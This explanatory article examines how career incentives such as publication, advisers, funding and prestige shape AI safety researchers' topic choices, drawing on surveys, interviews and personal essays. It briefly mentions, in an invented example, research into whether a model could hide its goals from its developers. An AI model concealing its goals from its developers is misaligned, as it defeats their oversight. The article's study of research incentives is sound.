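# Safety researchers' own accounts of career pressure on their research choices

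## What counts as an account of career pressure

AI safety research aims to reduce serious harm from AI systems. It covers misuse, such as a model helping someone make a weapon, as well as accidents and systems that people can no longer control. Alignment research is the technical work within the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Definitions of alignment vary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines it as creating or modifying AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values" and notes that the current emphasis is on behaviour. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) treats it as narrower than "safe AI development", its term for building systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accident.

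Capabilities research mainly makes AI systems more powerful or useful. Some work is both safety and capabilities research, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique but also makes models more helpful to their users.

An account here is a researcher's own statement of why they took up, reshaped or dropped a topic. Some safety researchers have said in surveys, interviews and personal essays that career pressures affected their research. Safety researchers work in university departments, non-profit research groups, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Others work independently on grants. The pressures vary by workplace. A doctoral student needs an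 adviser's approval and papers that reviewers will accept, a grantee needs the next grant, and a company researcher may have a large salary at stake.

### Why the choice of topic matters

In capabilities research, a poor choice of direction tends to show quickly, because researchers train a model, test it against a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment researchers have no equivalent loop. They want to know whether a deployed model will take harmful actions, but nobody can safely test this by deploying a sufficiently advanced model and watching. They have to study proxies, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, or experiments on weaker systems, and then judge how much these reveal about how the deployed model will behave.

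The paper is mainly about handing alignment research over to AI agents, but Bowkis and colleagues say the underlying difficulty affects human researchers too. They consider human judgement systematically flawed on some tasks, including deciding which research directions are worth pursuing and how to divide resources between them. An individual makes the same decision when picking a topic, but on a smaller scale than a whole field.

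Measurement is also weak elsewhere in AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which a model's performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict its real-world usefulness or risk. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores across dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capabilities and with the computing power used in training. A rising score on such a benchmark may therefore mostly reflect a more capable model.

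A researcher can spend years on a topic without learning whether the work reduced any risk, but will learn within months whether a conference accepted the paper or an employer made an offer. This difference explains why people in the field worry that the faster feedback decides what they work on, though it doesn't prove that they are right.

### Career pressure and its effects

Career pressure is an expected gain or loss in jobs, pay, funding, publications or standing that depends on what someone works on. If every safety job paid badly, low pay might drive people out of the field, but it would not count as career pressure here because it would give them no reason to prefer one safety topic to another. The expected gain or loss does not have to occur. A student who avoids a subject for fear of a hostile reception is under career pressure even if that reception would never have come.

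Researchers report three effects: choosing a topic, reframing it and abandoning it. The following cases are invented.

- **Choosing (invented).** A mathematics graduate believes that a neglected theoretical question matters most for safety. She takes up interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, because the groups she hopes to join are hiring for it.
- **Reframing (invented).** A postdoctoral researcher wants to know whether a model could hide its goals from its developers. Expecting reviewers to find this speculative, he submits the project as a study of reliability and replaces his hardest experiment with a standard benchmark.
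- **Abandoning (invented).** An independent researcher spends a year on risks from interactions between AI systems. She still thinks the problem important, but her funder prefers another area, and she moves there when the grant runs out.

Reframing means presenting work under a different description, or adjusting it, so that reviewers, advisers, funders or employers accept it. A new description may leave the research unchanged, but an adjustment changes what the researcher finds out. The invented postdoc did both. For a real case, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. One doctoral student told them of an adviser who cared about benchmarks and about achieving human-level AI. The student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary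 AI research. If the plan works, the thesis will keep much of the content the student cares about.

### Three statements that are easy to confuse

Discussions of career pressure often fail to distinguish between "I did this for my career", "others do this for their careers" and "the incentives would lead people to do this". Only the first is a person's account of their own choices.

All three appear in a single essay by Richard Ngo, *What just happened?*, about alignment researchers' part in advancing AI capabilities. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, writes that the appeal of money, prestige and proximity to power was "a large part of why I joined OpenAI originally". That is testimony, although it concerns his choice of employer and bears on his choice of topic only indirectly. He then says that he expects most people who joined earlier were less drawn to prestige than he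 was, but that similar emotional drives warped their reasoning too. This is an inference about other people's motives. It deserves some weight because he worked with some of them, but they may remember their reasons differently. He also argues that anyone can find a scenario in which a given line of research helps, so outside incentives easily draw people towards the scenarios that suit them. This is a general argument about how incentives could work, and it doesn't depend on his experience with safety researchers.

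Some texts make claims only about other people. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) argues that most of the field works on problems because they are easy, whether or not they matter for human survival. He says that he has to speculate about what researchers are thinking, and that they would probably call him unfair. Because his essay is a hypothesis about researchers, it should not count as their own account, even if many readers recognise themselves in it.

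The study by Delaney and colleagues is a clear example of reasoning from incentives. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by approach. Separately, they asked what each company stood to gain from each approach through reputation, regulatory compliance and more useful products. They deliberately left out the values of staff and leaders. Their method can suggest which topics a company has reason to favour, but it offers no evidence about why any particular employee picked one.

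Statements that begin with "we" are hard to classify. A researcher who writes that "we all chase publishable results" may be confessing, accusing colleagues or describing a system, and it is safer not to read the sentence as a confession unless the writer gives a personal example. Testimony is also imperfect evidence, because people can sincerely give a reason that was not the real cause of what they did (confabulation), and those who speak up may differ from those who stay silent (selection bias).

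### Other reasons for working on a topic

A research choice that looks like a response to career pressure may have at least four other explanations. Researchers may find some problems more interesting, or some kinds of evidence more convincing, than others. They also tend to do what they know how to do. They may go back to familiar problems because those are more comfortable than a hard question with no starting point. Or they may have honestly changed their minds about what is important or feasible.

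Skill, taste and career pressure can overlap, as interviews and a survey by Bo and colleagues show. They asked why researchers in AI safety and ethics do fewer studies with human subjects than they say would be valuable. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), technical researchers rated uncertainty about the methods as a barrier at 1.9 on average, compared with 0.87 among sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with its social setting. That barrier looks like a matter of skill. Some interviewees were put off by the messiness of human data, which is closer to taste. Others mentioned that such methods carry little prestige in their communities, which is career pressure. An outside observer could not tell these reasons apart, because in each case the researcher does not run human studies.

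An honest change of view can also look like surrender to career pressure. Wentworth imagines a newcomer who spends months on the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, correctly concludes that she is making no headway, and moves to technical governance. Her record would show that she abandoned a hard topic. He also imagines a newcomer who studies debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue before a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, feels that he is making progress and continues, and funders keep paying him. Neither newcomer chose a topic to advance a career. But if funders treat enough people this way, the field fills up with topics that yield visible results, and interviews with everyone in it might find no one who knowingly chose a topic for career reasons.

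Wentworth also thinks that many newcomers lack the technical skill to see how to approach the hardest problems, and that they flinch from those problems and justify it afterwards. One reviewer on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers discuss their work, replied that much of what he criticises is correct prioritisation of tractable problems, and that most of the essay comes down to a difference in taste. Another found the description of flinching insightful but argued that people can do great alignment work by following their curiosity. The disagreement is partly about which problems are worth working on, so knowing researchers' motives would not fully settle it.

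A useful test is whether the researcher would have made the same choice if pay, publication prospects and standing had been equal across topics. If so, career pressure was not the deciding cause, even if the researcher noticed it and welcomed the benefits. The test can be hard to apply because most choices probably have several causes, which are not always separate. Skills often result from earlier career decisions, and a student may pick up an adviser's taste along with the adviser's approval.

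### When a career reason is a good reason

A researcher who describes career pressure is not necessarily admitting a mistake. Without a job, a grant or computing resources, a researcher may achieve little on any topic, so it can make sense to take a publishable project now in order to work on something more important later. The invented mathematics graduate may be right to go into interpretability, for example if the training lets her return to her theoretical question with better tools.

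Research that helps an academic's career can also be a good use of resources. Delaney and colleagues suggest that universities may be particularly well suited to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate a model's internal workings into concepts that people understand. The work does not require the largest models, which academics often cannot access, and it lends itself to publication. An academic who chooses it partly in order to publish may still be well placed to do it.

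Deciding whether a research choice was a mistake requires some view of what the research was supposed to accomplish. Researchers use the term "theory of impact" for an explicit explanation of how a piece of research would reduce risk from AI. Ngo recalls one that circulated at OpenAI for WebGPT, a project that let language models browse the internet. The theory was roughly that models able to look things up would be more honest. This was apparently enough to attract several researchers who cared about alignment. By Ngo's account, WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose success drew many billions of dollars into AI development.

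Other people can check a stated theory of impact, which is an advantage over an appeal to interest or intuition. Ngo worries that researchers can also use one to justify work they chose for other reasons. Because the future could go in so many ways, a clever person can usually construct a path from a preferred project to a safer world. A theory of impact is therefore better evidence of what a researcher was prepared to defend than of why they began the work.

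### Drift

Much of this discussion reflects a larger claim that the field has drifted. Drift is a change in what safety researchers work on that happens for reasons other than the work's expected value for safety and lowers that value. Here, the claimed reason is career incentives. The change, its cause and the loss of value each need separate evidence.

Of the company papers that Delaney and colleagues collected, 39% concerned better ways of using human feedback and 24% concerned mechanistic interpretability, while none dealt specifically with risks from interactions between AI systems. These shares cover the whole period, so they show where companies concentrated their published work but not whether the balance changed, which would require shares from at least two points in time.

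Even a clear change in research direction may have a cause other than career pressure. In a paper that Ngo quotes, researchers at Anthropic explained that they had turned to training a general language assistant because capable general-purpose models had become available to study. This is a plausible reason, since new technology does make new experiments possible. Ngo doubts that it was everyone's real reason, but he says he does not know which of them were sincere and which were rationalising.

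The loss of value is the hardest part to establish, because it requires comparing the research people did with the research they would otherwise have done, and the field struggles to measure the value of either. Ngo argues that the meaning of "alignment research" has broadened to include work that mainly advances capabilities, and he blames incentives and a widespread fear of criticising powerful people. He no longer considers the field's work robustly good for the world, but he says he cannot reliably judge whether speeding up AI has been bad overall. Someone could accept his account of how the term changed and still doubt that safety is worse off.

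Self-reports help because publication records show what people worked on but not why, and a topic dropped early may leave no paper. Bo and colleagues give much the same reason for questioning researchers directly: a literature review covers published work, while researchers can describe what drew them to a method or kept them away from it.

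## What surveys and interview studies have asked and found

Since 2021, several groups have surveyed or interviewed AI safety researchers about related matters, such as what stops people from using a method, which research directions look promising, and what mistakes the field has made. Some answers mention career pressure, but none of the studies below was designed to measure it. The newest study, by Bo and colleagues, is the most useful here because it combines numerical ratings of career concerns with interviews in which people describe them.

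### Barriers to research with people

Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which attracts technical safety researchers as well as people in ethics and policy. They contacted attendees with some research record, such as a published paper or a senior post, and found others through social media and by searching for people who had written influential papers. They paid no one. Of the 93 respondents, 32 described their main area as technical, 26 as sociotechnical, 25 as governance and 10 as normative (philosophy and ethical theory). About 71% worked or studied at universities. Only seven worked in industry, so the survey is weak evidence about AI companies.

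The respondents rated how severely various factors had affected their ability to do research with human subjects, meaning research that collects data directly from people through interviews, surveys, experiments and the like. These are the mean ratings for six of the twelve factors, on the scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means high impact:

| Barrier | All respondents | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
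| Lack of time | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Lack of collaborators or advisers | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Concerns about acceptance at usual publication venues | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Concerns about career opportunities | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Career opportunities received the lowest rating of the twelve, both in the whole sample and among technical researchers. Governance researchers worried somewhat more about publication (1.3), but the disciplines did not differ significantly on either publication or careers.

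Bo and colleagues also asked researchers how often they used various human-subject methods and how much they would want to use them. In every discipline, researchers wanted to do more of this work than they did. Their ratings suggest that the main obstacles are practical, and the interviews show that these can be large. One technical researcher had a fully developed proposal for a neuroscience-based study of how people interact with AI, at an estimated cost of $300,000, but had to give it up after losing a major grant. Another interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000.

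### Three students' stories

The interviews give a different impression. Bo and colleagues interviewed 17 of the survey's respondents, 14 of them at universities, and identify them by number. Three students' remarks are directly relevant to career pressure.

P17, a doctoral student, planned to fit personal interests into a thesis that would look like ordinary AI research. The student had not persuaded the adviser ("I don't think I've been able to get through to him") and had resorted to contacting strangers and joining student communities to find people with similar interests. This is a first-person account of reframing research under pressure from one person, the adviser, who had a great deal of power over the student's degree.

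P5 worked in a highly theoretical research group and was interested in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. She found it hard to establish credibility in both areas, partly because they have incompatible publication norms. She also feared that if she ran human studies, colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research and assume that she was only there because she was a woman. "I want to be accepted as a theoretical researcher," she said. Her fear for her standing kept her from pursuing the work. A man in the same group might have faced the publication problem but not the fear of being dismissed because of his gender, so colleagues with the same research interest can face quite different pressures.

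P9 described a colleague who was running large-scale research with human subjects but wanted to go back to benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers score AI models. With a benchmark, P9 said, "you can spend a few months and get a good result". The colleague might have given a different reason, for example that the human study was tedious or was not working. P9 was also personally discouraged by mentors who opposed working with human subjects.

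A fourth student, P2, suggested that safety researchers might find work on human-computer interaction more appealing if people described it in different terms and gave different motivations for it. P2 did not claim to have done this. Bo and colleagues are more worried about this sort of adaptation. They note that some junior researchers have to hide their interest in human methods entirely, and they recommend joint supervision so that a student does not depend on a single adviser's agenda.

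### How low ratings and strong stories can both be true

Technical researchers gave career concerns a mean rating of 0.83, which could reflect heavy pressure on a few people or light pressure on most. The mean would have been about the same, 0.8, if one in five had chosen 4 and the rest 0, or if four in five had chosen 1 and the rest 0. Bo and colleagues think that career and publication pressures, though low overall, "can be acutely constraining for specific individuals".

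The interviewees also differed from the wider sample. They had volunteered for a follow-up conversation, and Bo and colleagues think they were probably already engaged with human research. P5, for example, wanted to run user studies, so she had reason to worry about what they would do to her career. Someone who had never wanted to run one would have no such worry, and would rate the barrier at 0 or skip the question, which applied only to people for whom it was relevant.

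Some career pressure may be hidden in the other ratings. Whether a study takes too much time depends partly on how many papers a student needs before applying for jobs. If P9's colleague had filled in the same form, they might have rated lack of time high and career opportunities low. The form's single item for "lack of collaborators or advisors" also does not quite fit P17, who had an adviser but not a sympathetic one. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the interview themes did not always match the survey items.

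Not all of this should be counted as career pressure, though. Professors with permanent posts also have limited time, and $300,000 is a lot to spend on a single study, whatever the researcher's ambitions.

The question covered only one family of methods, which is a more basic limit. The hypothetical mathematics graduate who took up interpretability for the jobs could honestly rate career concerns at 0, because they played no part in whether she interviewed people. Another researcher might avoid human studies because she fears reviewers, yet still work on the topic she thinks most important. We can therefore infer very little from the 0.83 figure about how many technical researchers choose their topics for career reasons. It is fair evidence against the narrower claim that safety researchers seldom study people mainly because they fear for their careers.

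### The AE Studio survey of alignment researchers

In 2024, AE Studio, a for-profit company that does its own alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, almost all of them through a post on the forum LessWrong. The company promised to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible respondent (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*).

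The questionnaire had three parts. The first covered demographics and the respondent's role in the field. The second used standard psychological scales for personality, moral values, self-control, risk-taking and willingness to wait for rewards. In the third, respondents rated how far they agreed with statements about alignment research and then predicted what the community as a whole believed. Optional free-text questions included one on what the field neglects and why. Respondents did not have to say why they had chosen their own topics.

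Respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work. But they generally did not think alignment research was on track to solve the problem, or that existing work covered the range of plausible approaches well. Berg and colleagues suspect that people prefer interpretability and evaluations because these allow "more direct, tangible, measurable, and prestigious progress" in the short term.

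That is a guess, since the survey didn't ask respondents the reasons for their preferences. If it were a finding, it would be strong evidence of career pressure. Respondents may have judged that these areas would reduce risk most, even if the field as a whole was falling short. Berg and colleagues also disclose that their company is interested in neglected approaches, most of which would probably belong to the unpopular theoretical category. Attributing the popular choices partly to prestige suits that interest, but the explanation could still be right.

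Respondents' predictions about their colleagues' views are more informative. They were good at guessing which research directions their colleagues favoured, so a researcher who wanted approval would have known which directions to choose. But their guesses would be just as accurate if people in the field had read the same arguments and come to agree. Respondents also expected the community to see alignment and capabilities research as incompatible, when most respondents did not. Some researchers may therefore avoid projects for fear of disapproval that few of their colleagues would express, though the survey cannot show whether anyone has done so.

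In their free-text answers, respondents described a small, insular community strongly influenced by a few leading thinkers. Some worried that unclear standards might reward good communication over real research progress. Berg and colleagues had strong views on the questions, so they had a language model summarise these answers. They published the anonymised responses alongside the summary. The complaints are about the field's incentives in general and include no examples of respondents changing their own work.

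### The dispute over the sample

Soon after publication, a respondent questioned whether the survey had reached the right people. This person had heard about it in the Slack chat of AI Safety Camp, a programme that helps people start research projects in the field, when the camp's funding was in doubt. The $40 donation offered for taking part had been a strong reason to respond, and the respondent was unsure whether they counted as an alignment researcher. The camp received more of the donations than any other organisation, so others might have found the survey the same way.

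The critic also pointed out that about 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported pausing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who had not. The mix of newcomers and established researchers therefore affected the result, at least on that subject.

Berg and colleagues replied that so many people may have chosen the camp because it had publicly said it needed money. Only 7 of the 124 respondents had reported being involved with it. Around 80% of all respondents were receiving funding for their work, and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. The main results held when the team filtered the sample in different ways, and anyone could repeat this with the public data.

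The donation figures fit either explanation. The camp received $1,480 of the $3,720 that Berg and colleagues list. At $40 each, that is 37 of 93 donations, but only seven people reported involvement with the camp. The other 30 donors may have been outsiders who knew that the camp was short of money, or people who followed its chat without considering themselves involved. The reply makes it unlikely that camp participants dominated the sample, but it doesn't show that the sample represents the field.

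Another reader on LessWrong expected the respondents to be more junior and less involved than the phrase "alignment researcher" suggests, and thought that a survey from an unfamiliar for-profit company would put many people off or make them less candid. The team answered that the sample included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and many other organisations, and that $40 for a 15-minute survey was generous. This is a reasonable answer about who took part, but it does less to settle the worry about candour, which would matter a good deal if a future survey asked people whether they had bent their research to suit an employer.

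### Interviews about the field and about alignment

Two other interview projects were not designed to examine career pressure. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the non-profit research group FAR AI published in 2024, is based on interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The main questions were what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, what could prevent this, which research would help most, and what mistakes the safety community had made. None was about the interviewees' own careers. The interviewer looked for senior people with varied backgrounds and opinions who were easy to reach, and warned that the group might not represent the field.

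In answer to the question about mistakes, several interviewees commented on motives. Three thought the community was too close to the leading AI companies, where many safety researchers work and may have an interest in their employer's success. Four said people in the field did not think independently enough. One of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many were "deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". Daniel Filan criticised newcomers for looking for the community-approved way to get involved. Holly Elmore, who favours public campaigning, accused safety researchers of using motivated reasoning to persuade themselves that the best way to save the world was the technical work they enjoyed.

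All of these claims are about other people. They have some value as insiders' observations, but Jorgensen's and Elmore's remarks also imply that the people concerned could not have reported the problem themselves. Elmore's complaint is about enjoyment rather than career pressure, since enjoying a problem is a reason to work on it even if it doesn't help one's career. The interviewer did not raise every subject with everyone, so "three interviewees" means that at least three held the view, and the other 14 may or may not have disagreed. Most of the quotations also appear under the speakers' names, which gives them little encouragement to admit choosing a topic for the money.

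Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher, came closer to asking about motives. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers, mainly about risks from advanced AI. Ninety-two were drawn from people who had submitted papers to two major conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and hardly any of the 97 worked on alignment. In the early interviews, Gates asked how they had come to their topic and what motivated them psychologically. Twenty-two people gave some kind of answer before Gates removed the question from the standard list.

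Gates also asked many of them whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who gave some response, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of these 13 said they would need to learn more about the problem, or need a more specific research question or some incentive to take it up. Those who were not interested tended to mention other priorities, skills and positions. A separate review, *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, cites a talk in which Gates reported that some researchers had already tried alignment work and that others felt unqualified. Researchers mentioned incentives as one consideration among several, often in the same answer as a lack of knowledge. Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments for AI risk, so the proportion who expressed interest does not represent machine-learning researchers in general.

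The same review covers two surveys of people who were trying to enter the field. In early 2021 AI Safety Support asked people interested in AI safety what would help them and, if they were not working on it, why not. Respondents in industry were much more interested than academics in jobs, internships, fellowships and "signaling value" (credentials that would impress others), while academics were more interested in reading lists and project ideas. An organiser estimated that half of the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, so many may have had little contact with research. In the other survey, 61 people who had taken the introductory course AGI Safety Fundamentals described their next steps. The great majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship, and only two planned to seek funding.

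Looking for a job is an ordinary way for newcomers like these to enter the field, and it need not affect which problem they work on once they arrive. But it suggests that many people first encounter the field's research agendas as those of possible employers. All of this material, including the AE Studio survey, is more than two years old, so it describes the pressures of an earlier period.

### Asking about pressure directly

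For *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape*, Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues (2025) surveyed software-engineering researchers who had published in six leading venues between 2023 and 2025, and received 457 responses. They asked directly whether people felt under pressure to link their research to generative AI, or to collaborate with AI researchers, in order to stay relevant, progress in their field or secure funding. The paper reports that 58% did, and that 55% felt pressure to learn about and use generative AI tools. It is not entirely clear from the paper whether these percentages cover all respondents or only the 339 who used generative AI in their research.

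In written comments, one researcher claimed that "in the project proposal, you MUST mention something about GenAI; otherwise, you're irrelevant". Another thought that software engineering had become "a second-class AI community".

This result contrasts sharply with the low career ratings from AI safety and ethics, but the two aren't comparable, because Trinkenreich and colleagues asked about the subject of people's research, while Bo and colleagues asked about obstacles to a method. The software engineers were also under pressure to move towards a fashionable subject, and many safety researchers already work on one. The wording of the software engineering survey may have raised the figure too, because it suggested motives to respondents and combined several of them. Someone could say yes after adding a sentence about AI to a grant proposal or after abandoning ten years of work on another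 topic. Respondents could also have felt pressure without giving in to it. That survey still shows that many academics will admit to career pressure over their subject matter when asked plainly.

Fast Grants, a programme that gave scientists quick funding during the COVID-19 pandemic, offers a better model for studying research choices. Its 2021 survey asked scientists whether they would change their research if they could use their funding without constraints. This question is better than a list of barriers because it concerns the respondent's own work, covers topics as well as methods, and allows a comparison between what people do and what they would otherwise do. People can also answer it without accusing themselves of careerism, since wanting more freedom from funders is not shameful.

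A survey question about funding would need some changes for alignment researchers, because funding is only one of the pressures on them. A company researcher with a generous budget might still worry about promotion or colleagues' approval. A fuller version would ask people to imagine that pay, publication prospects and standing were the same for every topic, then ask what they would do instead and why. A researcher freed from all constraints might turn to a neglected safety problem, or to enjoyable mathematics with no bearing on risk, and only the first answer would support the claim that career incentives pull people away from more valuable work. People could still easily get their answers wrong, because they would be predicting what they would do in an imaginary situation.

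None of the studies described here asked alignment researchers such a question. Bo and colleagues came closest by comparing the methods people use with the methods they would like to use, but this comparison doesn't remove the influence of career incentives. These studies are a small selection, and another survey may have asked the question. In a comment on the review of field-building surveys, the organisers of a series of research events called Alignment Jams mentioned a possibly relevant survey of "pain points" in AI safety, conducted partly in person with several leading researchers. The results were never part of the public discussion, but the organisers offered to share the anonymised answers privately.

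## Accounts from universities: papers, advisers and reframing

In essays and interviews, students and academics describe what happened to their own research. These accounts provide some of the information missing from the surveys. Most of the essays advise people who are considering a PhD or have just started one.

The usual explanation of how universities shape research is that students need papers to graduate and get their next job, reviewers accept some kinds of work more readily than others, and advisers control much of a student's time and funding. On this account, students pick topics that will satisfy reviewers and advisers, or describe their topics in a way that will. Many researchers argue that this happens, but fewer say that it happened to them, and some of the clearest cases come from neighbouring fields.

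### The need for papers

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by someone who quit a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany. The author found that academics often asked whether a project idea would make a publishable and popular paper before they considered what it would do for safety. The author observed this in colleagues, but quit because of unhappiness, low productivity and a loss of belief that the work had any impact. The author also regularly gave up on research ideas, but for lack of computing power rather than because of career pressure.

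In *Career Advice*, Geoff Keeling writes that prestige first drove him to research, and that early on he spent far too much time following academic trends and too little thinking about what mattered to society. He got the prestige but found his work less satisfying. His account shows that people will admit to choosing topics for standing, but because he is writing about research careers, we can't infer from it how often this happens in alignment.

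A graduate student at MIT gave a much fuller account in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their time and money. The student works on catastrophic biological risks and has a background in synthetic biology and deep learning. This field isn't AI safety either, but its researchers are in a similar position because the techniques they hope will reduce a large risk can also increase it.

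The essay warns that academic incentives will "poison your brain" and can turn anyone into a "status monster". In the discussion underneath, the student said that people who want to reduce biological risk end up publishing tools that speed up biotechnology in general, and that people who want to make AI safe end up doing work that almost entirely advances capabilities. "I know this happens because I've done it," the student wrote. The student's most successful paper was almost entirely this kind of work. The student was still unsure whether it had been a mistake, and thought it would be narrowly justified only if the credibility it brought led to something really good later.

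The student also admitted that a substantial part of the reason for doing a PhD was to be credible to "fancy people types", such as policymakers. This testimony is unusually useful because it concerns a named paper and is unflattering to the writer. The student further claims in the essay that the same thing happens to people much better than its readers, but this is an inference about others.

The student's remedy was to decide in advance what the degree was for. A PhD can provide technical skill, research practice, a network of researchers, a credential, publications that impress other scientists, or a quick route to useful work, but few programmes provide all of these. Someone who mainly needs the credential could meet the publication requirement as fast as possible and spend the remaining time on projects that matter more. The student also advised staying in touch with people outside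 academia who share the same aims, since a PhD can last seven years. It is hard to know how well these measures limit the pressure, because a person whose judgement has already shifted may not notice.

### What reviewers reward

The best evidence on reviewers comes from another field related to alignment research, AI for social impact, which applies AI to problems such as homelessness and maternal health in poor communities. For *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 experienced researchers between March and August 2025, most of them at universities in richer countries. They wanted to know why so few projects in the field reach the people they are meant to help, and one answer was the pressure to publish.

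One interviewee recalled that early in their career no venue existed for fieldwork papers. The only way to publish fieldwork was to "smuggle it in" by writing a paper about a new method for an ordinary AI venue and presenting the fieldwork as an application. Reviewers gave the application less weight, so the researcher put a lot more effort into technical improvements that "really were not that useful".

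In this first-person account, reframing changed the work as well as its label, because the researcher spent time that could have gone into the fieldwork on methods instead. One of the paper's own authors reported something similar. The practical constraints of a real project had made its mathematics complicated but not insightful, so this author added trivial hardness theorems, which are proofs that a problem is difficult for computers to solve, to satisfy traditionally minded reviewers.

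Other interviewees described the pressure without saying they had given in to it. One said that a student's peers can publish about three papers a year, while a student on a field project may spend months on engineering with no clear route to a paper. Another said they had to balance novelty against usefulness, and thought the partner organisation might never have used the team's methods if the team had worried only about novelty.

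Majumdar and colleagues recruited people who had published at venues for socially useful AI, along with some of their co-authors, so the sample missed anyone who had left the field before publishing. We can learn from the interviews how successful researchers got past reviewers, but not how many others dropped their topics. Several of the venues were dedicated tracks of the kind the first interviewee had lacked. A field that builds its own venues can reduce the need for reframing, although reviewers there will have their own tastes.

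### What advisers control

An adviser can stop a project before any reviewer sees it. The doctoral student who told Bo and colleagues about fitting personal interests into an ordinary-looking thesis was responding to this kind of control. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* argues that if a supervisor hates an idea, the student probably won't pursue it, even if it is good. Some students have even less choice, because a professor with a grant has hired them for a specific project. Professors in turn need to impress grant committees, so many crowd into fashionable areas.

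Advisers also have a stake in what their students publish. Caspar Oesterheld, writing near the end of his computer science PhD, says that supervisors in the field are normally co-authors on their students' papers. He thinks this is more reasonable than it looks, because it gives supervisors credit for helping students do well. But it also gives them a reason to prefer topics that will produce papers. Oesterheld doesn't claim that this norm changed what he worked on.

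Students have shared ways of coping. *How to do a PhD in AI safety*, by a PhD student in the field, advises readers to develop a research agenda that differs from their supervisor's, and to win the help of senior academics by working hard or "framing things to their tastes". The second suggestion recommends reframing but doesn't show that the author did it, since the author compiled most of the advice from other people. The author admits to frequently not following the advice, but it covers everything from time management to slide design. Another doctoral student, who had switched to AI safety, wrote in an online discussion that they had purposely chosen committee members who were easy to get along with, which may leave more room to choose a topic freely.

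### Describing safety to academics

Safety researchers have also advised one another on how to describe their work. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Marius Hobbhahn (2022) recommends speaking the language of academics and opening with a technical problem, such as interpretability or "uncontrollability", leaving alignment and human extinction risk for later. He adds that academics care about their citation counts and their ability to publish. His advice concerns conversations, and researchers could follow it without changing their experiments.

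Academics' view of alignment was a reason for such caution. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Celia Ford quoted him in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a December 2025 article in the AI publication Transformer. Other researchers had found that machine-learning academics respected words such as "robustness" and "uncertainty" but not "value alignment".

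By the time of Ford's article, this had changed. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told her that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" with no shortage of students. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe had joked about why academics who study language processing were taking up mechanistic interpretability: students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "there is free pizza". The joke is weak evidence about any individual in that community, but it does suggest that the pressure to reframe may have reversed in some departments. A student who in 2020 might have presented safety work as ordinary machine learning could now gain by doing the opposite.

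### Critch's advice to separate career and safety

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch worried about that kind of relabelling. In an email that his correspondent later published with his permission, he objected to the common advice that anyone who cares about safety should go into capabilities research. He feared that people who followed it would feel pressure to pretend, to others or to themselves, that their work was relevant to safety. Companies and university departments would then fill up with concerned people, and everyone would have a false sense that someone was dealing with the problem.

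Critch had seen this happen among environmental scientists. Some who care about climate change tell themselves that they are working on it when they study the roots of one species of tree. When he asked them how the research would help, they offered a long chain of "might"s or said that it was interesting in itself. He objected only to describing the research as climate change prevention.

Critch advises students to first go to a good graduate school and work on whatever helps them understand safety better, without asking whether it contributes anything to the field. Once they know enough to make real contributions, they should turn to safety research and start thinking about its effects on the world. In his view, early papers can be career steps, and students should be honest about that.

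One reader liked the idea of pursuing career growth and safety separately but doubted that anyone could separate the two kinds of research. The reader's example was data efficiency, or getting a model to learn from fewer examples, which is an established mainstream topic and looks like capabilities research. But to teach an AI system human values, a developer will need examples of those values, which are slow to collect. If the system needs fewer examples, a developer racing competitors is less tempted to cut corners.

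Another case from the discussion was adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Some researchers suspected that a model's vulnerability to these inputs is closely linked to its ordinary error rate. If they are right, safety researchers who reduce the vulnerability and capabilities researchers who reduce the error rate are doing much the same work.

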